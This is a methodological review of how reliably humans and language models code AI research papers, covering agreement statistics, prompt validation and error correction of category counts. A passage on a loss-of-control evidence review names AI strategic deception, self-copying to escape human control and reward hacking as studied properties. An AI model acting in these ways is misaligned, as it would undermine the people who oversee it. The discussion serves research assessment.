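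If GPT-4o labelled about 22 of the 100 papers as level 3 or 4, the same share as in the full collection, the annotator rejected nearly half of those labels. By the annotator's standard, the headline figure would fall from 21.7% to about 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed. The false positive rate that Barez and colleagues report, 14.3%, is much lower than the share of labels rejected because it is calculated over all the papers that the annotator placed at the two lowest levels. Either figure supports their broader point that a fair number of researchers build on reasoning text without checking whether it is faithful.

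### The quality of the evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself. Some studies address several properties, so there are 25 study-property pairs. For each pair, three reviewers independently rated whether the test measured the right thing, whether it covered the property fully, and whether its results would apply outside the test. Each rating was "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient".

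A majority vote settled each rating, and fixed rules turned the three ratings into a verdict on the study. One "insufficient" rating made the study's evidence speculative. Two "reasonable" ratings gave a verdict of highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found evidence against the property. Most other combinations gave weakly plausible or weakly implausible. A second set of rules combined the studies of each property, and no property was rated highly plausible overall. The review's main conclusion is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a description of the evidence rather than a probability.

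All three reviewers gave the same rating in 45 of the 75 cases (60%). Fleiss' κ was 0.24 and AC1 was 0.67, and they again differ widely because one label was very common. Readers can calculate agreement for each label from the published ratings.

| Rating | Times a reviewer gave it | How often another reviewer gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 24 | 42% |
| Caution | 177 | 84% |
| Insufficient | 24 | 25% |

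The reviewers agreed mostly on the "caution" rating. They seldom agreed on the other two, which are the only ratings that move a study out of the "weakly" class under the rules.

The rules also magnify disagreement. When they are applied to each reviewer's own ratings, all three arrive at the same verdict on only 9 of the 25 pairs (36%). The only "highly" verdict in the review concerns a test of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which found evidence against the property:

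| | Measures the right thing | Covers it fully | Applies outside the test | Verdict under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Reviewer 2 | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |
| Reviewer 3 | Caution | Reasonable | Caution | Weakly implausible |
| Majority vote | Reasonable | Reasonable | Caution | Highly implausible |

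Two of the three reviewers would have called the property weakly implausible, but voting on each rating separately produced "highly implausible". In two other cases, a study of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a system is scored) and one of persuasion, two reviewers' ratings led to a verdict of speculative, but the vote led to weakly plausible. The three reviewers' individual ratings would have made 8, 5 and 8 of the 25 verdicts speculative, while the majority vote made only 4 speculative. Voting this way therefore made the evidence look somewhat stronger overall than any single reviewer judged it.

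The main conclusion mostly doesn't depend on which of the three reviewers did the rating, even though their agreement was low (κ = 0.24). When the rules are applied to each reviewer's ratings alone, no property becomes highly plausible, and most verdicts on properties stay the same. The clearest change is that persuasion becomes speculative under the third reviewer's ratings.

The conclusions of Uuk and colleagues' review depend on how strict its reviewers were as a group. Uuk and colleagues estimated that harsher reviewers would have found six of the eight properties speculative, while more generous ones would have found agency and strategic deception highly plausible. However, the review's own rules seem to forbid that rating for strategic deception, because one study found weak evidence against it.

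The reviewers may also have agreed partly because they could read the same AI-generated critiques of the studies. Their 75 ratings cover validity, not whether a study is evidence for or against a property. On self-copying, the review has one study for and one against, so reading either differently would change the verdict.

### One κ for many questions

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles for safety research, such as openness, independent verification and careful accounting of uncertainty. A coder scores a paper on each principle as 0 (absent), 1 (partial) or 2 (met). Navaie tried this on eight well-known papers. A second coder scored three of them, and the two coders agreed on 83% of the scores, with a weighted κ of 0.79. The weighting counts a disagreement between 0 and 2 as four times as serious as one between neighbouring scores.

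The coders scored three papers on eight principles and agreed on 20 of the 24 scores. Treating the scores as independent gives a 95% interval for agreement of 64% to 93%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the eight scores from each paper aren't independent. For any single principle, there are only three comparisons, one per paper.

Pooling the principles may also have raised κ. All eight papers scored 0 on full reporting and on uncertainty accounting, and two other principles averaged exactly 1 in every group of papers. Coders who had learned that some principles are almost never met and others are usually half met could agree on many scores without being able to tell a good paper from a bad one. Navaie presents the 0.79 as a sign that someone else can use the rubric, not as proof that the rubric is reliable, and the figure can't support much more than that.

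Even when κ is high, the conclusions drawn from the scores can be wrong. The text describes independent adversarial verification as near zero in every group, but the average scores for that principle are 0.75 for papers on learning from human preferences and 1 for those on interpretability and robustness. The mismatch may arise because papers also get credit under this principle for making a study easy to repeat.

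Navaie has a firmer result from a separate pilot of ten alignment papers. None of the papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that do is 0% to 27.8%. But one person coded the pilot, and the interval assumes they missed nothing.

A much larger project reported a single κ for even more labels. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences and recorded which values the authors appealed to, such as performance, efficiency or novelty. *Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes the work, reports over 3,500 coded sentences and 67 values. Two people coded 40% of the papers, with a κ of 0.61.

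The coders recorded what each paper claimed without judging whether the claims were correct. A paper that claims its method generalises to new data counts towards "generalisation" even if the method fails on every other dataset. Coding claims is easier than rating evidence, and it suits a study of what researchers consider worth praising.

The map reports the share of papers that appeal to each value, and one labeled sentence is enough to count a paper. If a paper praises performance in five sentences and a coder has a 70% chance of catching each one, the coder will miss all five only 0.2% of the time. But if a coder wrongly sees some value in 2% of sentences, the chance of at least one false label in 35 sentences is 51%. Random errors like these would add papers to a value far more easily than they would remove them, so the shares for common values may be too high.

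The study found that performance was the most common value, followed by building on past work, generalisation and efficiency. Only 15% of the papers explained how their work met a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm. Agreement between coders (κ = 0.61) was too low to establish whether generalisation is really more common than efficiency. But if the field regularly discussed harm, coders would have had to miss a great many passages about it to arrive at 1%.

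### Results and bias ratings in medicine

Medical researchers have studied these problems for longer, and their easiest task looks simpler than anything in the AI studies. In a meta-analysis, a team copies numerical results from many trials and combines them. If the trials measured an outcome such as pain on different scales, the team first converts each result to a standardised mean difference:

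$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average scores of the treated and untreated patients, and $s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary.

Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007), in *Data Extraction Errors in Meta-analyses That Use Standardized Mean Differences*, recalculated the results of two randomly chosen trials from each of 27 published meta-analyses. In 10 of the 27 (37%), the standardized mean difference for at least one of the two trials was off by 0.1 or more, which matters because many common treatments have effects of only 0.1 to 0.5. The original teams had copied the wrong number of patients, average or standard deviation, or had reversed the sign, turning a benefit into a harm. When Gøtzsche and colleagues redid those 10 meta-analyses in full, seven were wrong, and in two of them a statistically significant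 effect appeared or disappeared.

Careless copying explains only part of the disagreement. Tendal and colleagues (2009), in *Disagreements in Meta-analyses Using Outcomes Measured on Continuous or Rating Scales*, gave ten people the same trials and the same review protocols. Pairs of them reached effect estimates within 0.1 of each other on 53% of trials, but on only 31% of meta-analyses. Many had chosen different time points, scales or control groups from the same paper, and each choice was defensible. They disagreed about which result was the finding, a choice the seven models in the interpretability study never had to make.

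AI papers probably make this step harder. Trials tend to have a main outcome that the researchers named in advance, while a machine-learning paper may report dozens of scores on different benchmarks. Geiger and colleagues also found machine-learning publications difficult to code because researchers from different disciplines disagree about what many basic terms mean.

Rating a trial's risk of bias is closer to what the loss-of-control reviewers did. Raters judge, for example, whether patients knew which treatment they were getting and whether the researchers left out unwelcome results. *Risk of Bias versus Quality Assessment of Randomised Controlled Trials* (Hartling et al., 2009) found κ values from 0.13 to 0.74, depending on the question. A later version of the standard rating tool had much more detailed guidance, but when Minozzi and colleagues (2020) tested it with four raters, κ for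 the overall rating was only 0.16. That tool rates the overall risk as high if the risk in any one area is high, so a single disagreement can change the overall rating, as it could with the "insufficient" ratings for loss of control.

The κ of 0.24 in that review is therefore low but not unusual for this kind of work. Medical reviewers have responded by having two people separately extract data from every study and rate it, and by publishing the reasons for each rating so that others can dispute it, though the judgments are still hard to make.

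### When moderate agreement is enough

An agreement coefficient alone can't show whether a conclusion is safe. Working out the conclusion again from each coder's labels is more informative. The headline of the loss-of-control review holds up under this test despite a κ of 0.24, because it claims only that no property had crossed a high bar. The interpretability study had an α of 0.56, but its finding of "roughly half" does not hold up, because it is an estimated share, and shares change whenever a coder is a little stricter.

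Comparisons between groups can also hold when coders agree only moderately. Joshi and colleagues found an average overclaim rate of 64% in papers that trace circuits inside models and 35% in applied papers. If Mistral Large is stricter than DeepSeek V3 about both kinds of paper, the gap could remain even though the two models produce different rates. The researchers provide every model's labels, so anyone can check whether all seven models found more overclaiming in the circuit-tracing papers. However, the sample included only seven applied papers, so the gap could still be due to which ones the researchers happened to choose.

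This reasoning fails if coders make more errors for one group than the other. GPT-4o's main error in the chain-of-thought audit affected papers that use reasoning text as a working part of a method. Comparing researchers who train models with those who only use them would exaggerate how much the researchers who train models rely on the text as an explanation.

Adding coders doesn't help much when each one consistently applies a different threshold. The average overclaim rate across the seven models is 51%, close to the original 53.5%, but leaving out Mistral Large would have lowered it and leaving out DeepSeek V3 would have raised it.

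Moderate agreement is least adequate for judging individual papers. All seven models agreed on the size of the gap between wording and method for only 41% of the claims, so a list of overclaiming papers would depend considerably on the coder. Joshi and colleagues named only two of the papers they had coded, both as examples of careful wording.

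## What changes when language models do the coding

In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*, Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) had a language model code 4,790 conference papers to measure how AI has changed software-engineering research. The experts who relabelled papers for the ACL Rolling Review study spent about eight minutes on each one. At that pace, coding all 4,790 would have taken one person about 640 hours.

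Some of a human coder's mistakes cancel out over many papers, but a model that applies a rule wrongly tends to repeat the mistake in every paper of the same kind, so coding more papers doesn't correct it. Whether the counts can be trusted depends on how the team writes its instructions and tests the model on papers that people have also coded.

### From codebook to finished labels

The team first turns its codebook into a prompt, the instructions the model receives with each paper. Human coders fill gaps in a codebook with what they learned in training, but the model has only the prompt. For *Refusal Tracing*, the invented paper, a prompt might give the rules for "method" and "analysis" and ask for a label, the sentence in the abstract that supports it, and a confidence rating. Saghi and colleagues kept a record like this for every paper, along with the model's stated reasons. Anyone checking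 a label will find the supporting text most useful, because the stated reasons may not reflect how the model chose the label.

A prompt reflects its writer's own reading of the codebook. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on making distant policy risks feel close, two raters together wrote a codebook for participants' written answers. One of them adapted it into a prompt, and the model's labels matched that rater's more closely than the other's. A team that tests a model only against the person who wrote its prompt will probably overestimate how closely its labels match other raters'.

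*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examines how many studies in every field of science use AI as a research method, with about 227 million works to code. It used two prompts. The first had the model copy out the sentences that describe a study's methods, and the second had it list those methods and mark each one as AI or not. This kept many passing mentions of AI out of the count, but the errors still included reviews that discuss AI without using it and terms such as "artificial limb". The study used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from September 2024, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

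The team also has to decide how much of each paper the model will read. Castro-Torres and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, coding each one once from its abstract and once from its methods section. The table shows the share of articles that the model labelled as using AI.

| Published | From the abstract | From the full text |
|---|---|---|
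| Up to 2019 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| 2020–2024 | 4.6% | 12.4% |
| All years | 2.1% | 7.6% |

Abstracts leave out most of the AI use that the model found in the full text. The share also grows faster in abstracts, roughly quadrupling between the two periods, while in the full text it slightly more than doubles. Authors may have become more likely to mention AI in their abstracts. However, nobody checked the full-text labels by hand, so the full-text share of 7.6% may include more false alarms. An abstract is usually enough for coding a paper's main contribution, but it is a poor source for details that authors might mention only in passing, such as how they labelled their data.

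### Testing the prompt

Before coding the whole collection, the team compares the model's labels with human labels on a sample, reads the disagreements and rewrites the prompt. This usually improves the prompt, but the sample is no longer a fair test of it. Suppose a team tries 15 prompts on the same 100 papers, and each would match human coders on 80% of papers in the long run. If the prompts made unrelated errors, the best score would average about 87% by luck alone. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the inflation is usually smaller, but the best score will still partly reflect luck. GPT-4.1's best score on contribution types in the Rolling Review study has this problem.

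The remedy is to revise the prompt on one set of papers and test it on another. *The As-If Machine* calibrated its codebook on 60 answers, froze the codebook and prompt, and then tested the model on 200 new answers. Some of the 200 were selected using a model's label, to get enough examples of the target category. Because this can inflate agreement, the paper also reports results for the 100 answers drawn at random.

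Information can also leak from the model into the test when people change their labels after seeing the model's. The five coders for *When AI Meets Science* first settled their own differences, then held a second round to reach agreement with the model, which produced the labels the study calls the "ground truth". Measured against those labels, the model's precision rose from 83.0% to 85.8% and its sensitivity from 96.2% to 97.9%, although the model hadn't changed.

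*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* reports a larger rise in agreement between the researchers and the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, scored papers from 1 to 4 on how far they engage with the other side of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, and how far they integrate the two. The researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves and reached a κ of 0.48 with the model for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing, which raised κ to 0.68 and 0.62. The changes may well have improved the labels, but only the first pair of figures is evidence of independent agreement.

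Models can point out contributions that people overlook. In *From Citations to Contributions*, Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh (2026) asked researchers to pick the four most important references in each of 50 papers. After seeing a model's suggestions, the researchers wanted to add at least one of them in about 78% of cases, and in about 21% they said they had missed something important. Ebrahimi and colleagues still used the original choices in all their tests, because the suggestions might have swayed people. Other teams could likewise report agreement from the original labels, then use the corrected labels for the map.

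A test sample also has to include enough of the papers that the model rejected. The test sample in *Bridging the Gap* had 272 papers: all 172 that the model placed in one of three rare categories, plus 100 drawn from the remaining 3,364. Even if the model had placed all 100 correctly, a 95% interval would allow for about 100 missed papers among the 3,364. The final map has only 163 papers in the rare categories, so the true number of such papers could be much higher.

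### Human–model and human–human agreement

Saghi and colleagues compared their model with two human coders on the same 88 AI papers. The coders worked without seeing each other's labels or the model's. For each paper, they chose one of 22 software-engineering problems and one of three research postures: applying AI, evaluating or supporting its use, or questioning it and developing alternatives.

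| | Problem (22 labels) | Posture (3 labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two people | 65.9% | 86.4% |
| κ between the two people | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Agreement between the model and each person | 67.0% and 81.8% | 83.0% and 86.4% |
| κ between the model and each person | 0.64 and 0.80 | 0.59 and 0.68 |

The model agreed with each person on problems at least as well as the two people agreed with each other. Its agreement on posture was about the same or slightly lower, but with 88 papers, each of those κ values has a margin of error of nearly 0.2.

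The model did well on the clear cases and matched one human coder more often than the other on the rest. The two coders chose the same problem for 58 of the 88 papers, and the percentages imply that the model chose it too for at least 51 of those. On the 30 papers where the coders disagreed, the model matched one of them at least 14 times and the other at most 8 times. Saghi and colleagues don't explain why the model was closer to that coder, and a third person might have labeled the disputed papers differently.

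These figures don't cover everything on the map. The study's best-known result may be that 92.6% of recent AI papers address problems that software engineers were already studying before 2023. Saghi and colleagues say they treat this result with caution because nobody double-coded the judgment behind it, though the figure appears in both their abstract and their conclusion. They also compared the model with people on a random sample of 350 cases and found a κ of 0.72, but they don't specify which labels this covers.

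The finding that only 4.3% of AI papers question AI or develop alternatives has somewhat better support, because posture was part of the test. But at that rate, the 88 papers would have included only about four such papers, too few to show how well the model recognises them. The codebook's rule for ties is more reassuring than the κ, because it puts a paper in the questioning category whenever another category fits equally well, which pushes the 4.3% up.

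*When AI Meets Science* reports higher agreement between a model and human coders (κ = 0.81) than among the coders themselves (α = 0.64) on whether a study used AI methods, but the two figures probably aren't directly comparable. Each of 911 abstracts went to three of the five coders, who had half an hour of training. The α compares individual coders before discussion, whereas the κ compares the model with the labels the coders agreed on. Discussion removes slips, so individual coders would also have matched the agreed labels better than they matched one another.

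The team selected roughly equal numbers of abstracts that the model had labelled as using AI methods, other methods or no methods, although AI papers make up only a small percentage of the literature. This is a sensible way to get enough AI papers to test precision, but the sample then includes few of the ordinary abstracts where missed AI papers would be found. The model's sensitivity in the full collection is therefore probably well below the reported 96% to 98%.

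The study also appears to misinterpret its errors. It reports 6.7% false negatives and 0.88% false positives, and concludes that it is unlikely to have overestimated the use of AI. But its precision and sensitivity imply at least five false positives for every false negative in the sample, so the two labels have probably been swapped. The sample would need reweighting to match the full collection before anyone could tell whether the model's count is too high or too low.

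### The case for treating models like human coders

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* argues that when a model and a person disagree, researchers shouldn't assume the model is wrong. The study repeated yes-or-no coding tasks from 14 published political-science studies, with 100 texts for each. Three doctoral students, who were also the study's authors, coded all the texts without training or discussion. Thirteen models released between May 2024 and April 2026 used the same codebooks.

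The researchers then divided the tasks into the seven on which the students agreed most and the seven on which they agreed least.

| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| α among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| α between models and students, except for the oldest model | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one student when the other two agreed | 0.89 | 0.81 |
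| Models' agreement with one student when the other two disagreed | 0.66 | 0.65 |

Models and people had trouble with the same texts. The models also disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the students as on texts that didn't. The researchers paid 165 crowdworkers to code 20 texts each. The crowdworkers also disagreed more on the difficult texts, but they agreed with the students much less than the models did. If a model's disagreements with people had been mostly its own errors, they would have been spread more evenly across the texts people found easy and hard.

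The researchers also tested a rewritten codebook for one task, which asked whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the students reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the smaller, older models did worse with the longer instructions. This is good evidence that vague rules cause disagreement, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the students wrote the new rules after coding these texts and then tested them on the same texts, another case of tuning and testing on one sample.

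"Equivalence" here means that models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, which is a low standard in this comparison. The researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. But training often passes on unwritten rules, which the models would not have had. GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, also helped draft the codebooks, though the researchers checked its drafts against the original articles.

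A language model can agree with human coders as often as they agree with each other and still produce different counts, which is the larger problem for someone mapping a field. If every disagreement comes from the model adding a label the human coders left off, the category could come out much larger than in the human coding.

### The case against relying on agreement

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had an expert judge labels without knowing who had assigned them. The labels were for 2,560 messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI system, and each message could receive any number of the codebook's 72 labels. Three people coded the messages after three rounds of joint practice. Five models, ranging from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 (both 2026), coded them separately.

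The models did badly by the usual standard, agreement with human coders, but an expert preferred their labels almost as often as people's. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.52 between two people's labels and 0.30 between a model's and a person's. An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of label sets, 555 of which paired a person with a model. The researcher had a preference in 515 of those 555, choosing the person's labels in 265 cases (51.5%) and the model's in 250 (48.5%).

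The near tie conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Overlap with human coders | How often the expert preferred it to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.32 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.34 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.28 | 37.3% |

Each preference rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so only the last two are clearly different from an even split. The three models that agreed most with people were also the three the expert liked best. Agreement was therefore somewhat useful for telling strong models from weak ones, even though it was misleading about how the strong models compared with people.

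The results for single labels show how this can happen. The human coders agreed fairly well on when a message was about developing English language skills (0.48). When only one side of a pair had used that label, the expert supported it 61% of the time if it came from a model and 30% if it came from a person. The human coders seem to have shared a habit of using this label too rarely. For tiered scaffolding, which means giving pupils different levels of help, the expert supported 86% of the disputed human uses and 27% of the models'. Teachers often imply tiered scaffolding without stating it. These percentages are rough because half the labels had 18 or fewer disputed uses.

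The study relied on one expert, and Liu and colleagues accept that another might have sided with the human coders. The expert may also have favoured longer lists of labels. The three models the expert liked best assigned between 1.64 and 2.10 labels per message, compared with 1.52 for the human coders, while GPT-4o left 41% of messages without any label. Someone comparing two lists of labels can easily spot a missing one, and may be more forgiving of an extra one that is roughly right.

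Models agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another in *Observational Equivalence*, but much less well in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. The human coders' preparation may explain part of the difference. In the first study, political-science students had only the written codebook, like the models. In the second, the coders of teachers' messages had practised together and built up shared habits. The second task was also harder, with 72 labels instead of a yes-or-no question. Neither study used research papers, where a coder may need technical knowledge to see what is new.

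Both studies weaken the assumption that human labels are correct by default. The blind comparison is the most useful part of Liu and colleagues' method for a team mapping AI research. The team could take the papers on which its model and its human coders disagree, hide who assigned each label, and ask two or three specialists which label fits better. It would not need hundreds of comparisons if it concentrated on the categories its conclusions depend on.

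### Consistent models and unanimous models

Models usually repeat their own labels more reliably than people do. In the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues, people familiar with each of the 50 papers divided 100 points among its sections according to how much each section contributed, then repeated the task later. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, also did this twice.

| Agreement between the two rounds | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
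|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the sections | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Same section ranked first | 74% | 92% |
| Average difference in weights (0 means identical, 2 is the maximum) | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues warn that consistency doesn't make the model more accurate, since a model can repeat the same bias every time. Their results suggest that one such bias might be favoring longer sections. A formula that ranks sections by length alone had a correlation of 0.76 with Claude's rankings and less than 0.67 with the human ones. Length is a reasonable clue to importance, but a coder who relied on it too much would be very consistent but would undervalue short sections with important ideas.

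Saghi and colleagues had the same problem with a survey of 244 researchers that they used alongside their map. One model coded all the answers, then recoded 150 of them and gave the same main theme 98% of the time. They call this self-consistency and rightly don't present it as evidence of accuracy. Recoding is still worth doing, because a model that changes its labels from one run to the next is unreliable. Four of the models in *Agreement Is Not Quality* coded the messages twice at settings meant to keep their output stable, and the share of exact matches ranged from 71% to 99%.

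Agreement among several models is better evidence that a paper was coded correctly than one model's agreement with itself, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If five coders each made independent errors on 10% of papers, all five would be wrong about the same paper only once in 100,000 papers. Language models learn from much of the same text and by similar methods, so their errors are far from independent.

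*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measured how many errors models share when they code political texts, using the Jaccard overlap between the texts that each pair of models got wrong. On two of the tasks, the overlap would have been about 0.12 or 0.13 if the errors were unrelated. It was 0.24 and 0.27 between current generative models and RoBERTa, an older kind of model that researchers train for each task. Among the generative models, it was about 2.2 times that, or more than one half.

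Using better models may not reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Two models, one from Google and one from Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The models studied predate mid-2025, so the exact figures may differ for newer ones.

When models make the same errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. These were exam-style questions with fixed answers. In paper coding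 there is often no best model to identify, so voting may do less harm there, but it still can't remove an error that most of the models share.

Agreement among models helps a team decide where to look first. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, human coders had also assigned a label 12% of the time when only one of the five models assigned it, and 63% of the time when all five did. But 32% of the labels that people assigned came from none of the models. *Observational Equivalence* recommends having people code a small random sample and then concentrate on texts that the models label differently. This is an efficient way to find unclear rules. For example, the seven models that recoded interpretability claims disagreed about the authors' wording. It will not find papers that every model mislabels in the same way, so the team also needs to read a random sample of the papers on which the models agree.

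### Models that write the codebook

In the work described so far, people decided on the categories, but *Bridging the Gap* also gave that job to a model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, another 2026 model, read the full text of the 163 papers in the three rare categories in random order, adding codes to a shared codebook as it went. It then reread every paper in a different order with the complete codebook, removing redundant codes and adding missing ones. The second reading corrects much of the advantage early papers have in shaping the categories. The model ended up with 94 codes, which it grouped into 15 themes.

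For each code in each paper, the model also recorded whether the paper endorsed a risk or safeguard, accepted it with conditions, contested it or just described it. Of 1,254 judgments, 70.9% were "endorse", 26.3% were "qualify" and only 1.4% (17 judgments) were "contest".

That last figure is surprisingly low, because 32 of the 163 papers were included specifically because they confront the other field. The model may be right if those papers attack the other field's priorities while endorsing the risks that concern their own. Or it may tend to code outright rejection as "qualify". Reading the 32 papers could show which explanation is correct, but the researchers say they had no time or resources to check this part of the coding independently.

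When one model invents the categories, applies them and picks the quotations that illustrate them, the quotations will make a mistaken category look well supported. Checking the labels against the model's codebook would catch only some of these mistakes, since the codebook might divide the papers badly. The team could also start again with the papers in another order, or with a different company's model, and see whether similar themes emerge. It could then give the finished codebook to people who hadn't seen the model's labels and test whether they can apply it. Until then, a list of 15 themes is a reasonable guide to what the papers discuss, but the percentages need more caution.

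### Guidance on validation and reporting

Four organisations that produce systematic reviews, Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, have issued a *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). Under the statement, researchers are responsible for their reviews, including the decision to use AI. According to Cochrane, they must also report their use of AI openly and ensure that it doesn't compromise the rigour of the work. The organisations also back the more detailed RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations, which cover the people who build and evaluate the tools as well as researchers.

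The rules don't yet set a minimum accuracy for AI. In 2025, Cochrane listed acceptable accuracy standards among the subjects it was still exploring.

*Observational Equivalence* recommends that researchers publish the codebook and report agreement among people, among models or between the two, calculated on a random sample of the collection. The problems in the other studies suggest that researchers should also report which papers they used to revise the prompt, whether people saw the model's labels before settling their own, and how well the model did on each label that matters to the conclusions.

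Readers also need the model's name and version. Saghi and colleagues released their codebooks, decision records and the label for every paper, which is more than most teams do. But their description of the procedure mentions only "a model coder", so readers can't tell from it whether the κ of 0.59 to 0.80 came from one of the best models of late 2026 or a much older one.

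## How coding errors change counts and trends

Suppose a collection has 1,000 papers, and 100 of them actually examine systems in public use. Three coders each label 960 papers correctly but make different kinds of mistakes.

| | Papers missed | Papers wrongly added | Count | κ with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 0.78 |
| Coder 2 | 0 | 40 | 140 | 0.81 |
| Coder 3 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0.73 |

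Coder 2 has the highest κ but a count that is 40% too high. Coder 1 made 40 mistakes but got the count exactly right, because the mistakes cancelled out. Every mistake lowers an agreement coefficient, but the error in a count is the number of papers wrongly added minus the number missed.

Errors also partly cancelled out in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a language model checked whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. Of its 24 mistakes, 8 were false positives and 16 were false negatives, so its estimate of the overall rate was only 4 percentage points too low.

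### From the observed share to the true share

Correcting a count requires two error rates. Sensitivity ($Se$) is the share of true members of a category that get its label, and specificity ($Sp$) is the share of non-members that do not. The false-positive rate is $1 - Sp$. If $\theta$ is the true share of papers in the category, the observed share $p$ consists of the members that the coder found plus the non-members that the coder wrongly added:

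$$p = Se \times \theta + (1 - Sp)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Coder 2 found every true member, so $Se$ is 1, and correctly rejected 860 of the 900 non-members, so $Sp$ is 0.956. The formula corrects the observed 14% to (0.14 + 0.956 − 1) / (1 + 0.956 − 1), or 10%, which is the true share.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

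The formula's denominator is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one who labels at random. When the denominator is small, the correction magnifies any error in the numerator. At 0.2, for example, misjudging the false-positive rate by one percentage point moves the corrected share by about five percentage points.

### How much has AI safety research grown?

The conference tracker has no published error rates, but its false-positive rate in 2019, the year with its lowest count of safety papers, was at most about 0.33%. Its language model labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety that year, and the rate would be that high only if all 9 were mistakes.

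In 2026 the model labelled 999 of 11,979 papers as safety, or 8.3%. The true share depends on both error rates:

| False-positive rate in 2026 | If the model found every safety paper | If it found 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33%, the most possible in 2019 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 6.9% |

False positives could have become more common as more authors mentioned safety in their abstracts. A false positive rate of 3% would mean that about 340 of the 999 papers were not really about safety. But the tracker's yearly shares are close to those in *Whose Safety?*, which removed papers that mentioned safety only in passing, so the tracker probably doesn't count many such papers. The two projects may still share other mistakes.

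The growth could be entirely false only if the false-positive rate had reached about 8% and roughly 960 of the 999 labels were wrong. The tracker's labels are public, so anyone who read a few dozen of the papers would notice that many errors.

The size of the growth is much less certain than its direction. The observed share rose 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but that figure depends on the 9 safety papers identified in 2019. If the model missed half of that year's safety papers because they used different vocabulary, the true 2019 share was about 0.67%. The growth would then be about twelvefold, or about eightfold if the true 2026 share was 5.5%.

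It is safer to start from 2023, when the model labelled 101 papers (1.5%) as safety papers. Even if all those labels were correct and the false-positive rate had risen to 3% by 2026, the share would have grown from 1.5% to 5.5%. This assumes that the model missed few safety papers in 2023, that 3% is a generous upper limit for 2026, and that the lack of NeurIPS papers for 2026 makes little difference. The three conferences had similar shares in earlier years, which supports the last assumption.

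Using the 2019 error rate to correct the 2026 count is generally risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a similar shortcut: comparing two AI models but measuring the grader's error rates on only one. In a test with biology questions, graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A team correcting a trend therefore needs error rates from each period.

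### Why small categories are fragile

The tracker put only 5 of its 2,328 safety papers under "model organisms", which are AI models trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. It put another 777 under alignment training, red-teaming, or scheming and deception, categories that could easily include misplaced work on model organisms. If 2% of those 777 belonged under model organisms, the count would be about 21 instead of 5.

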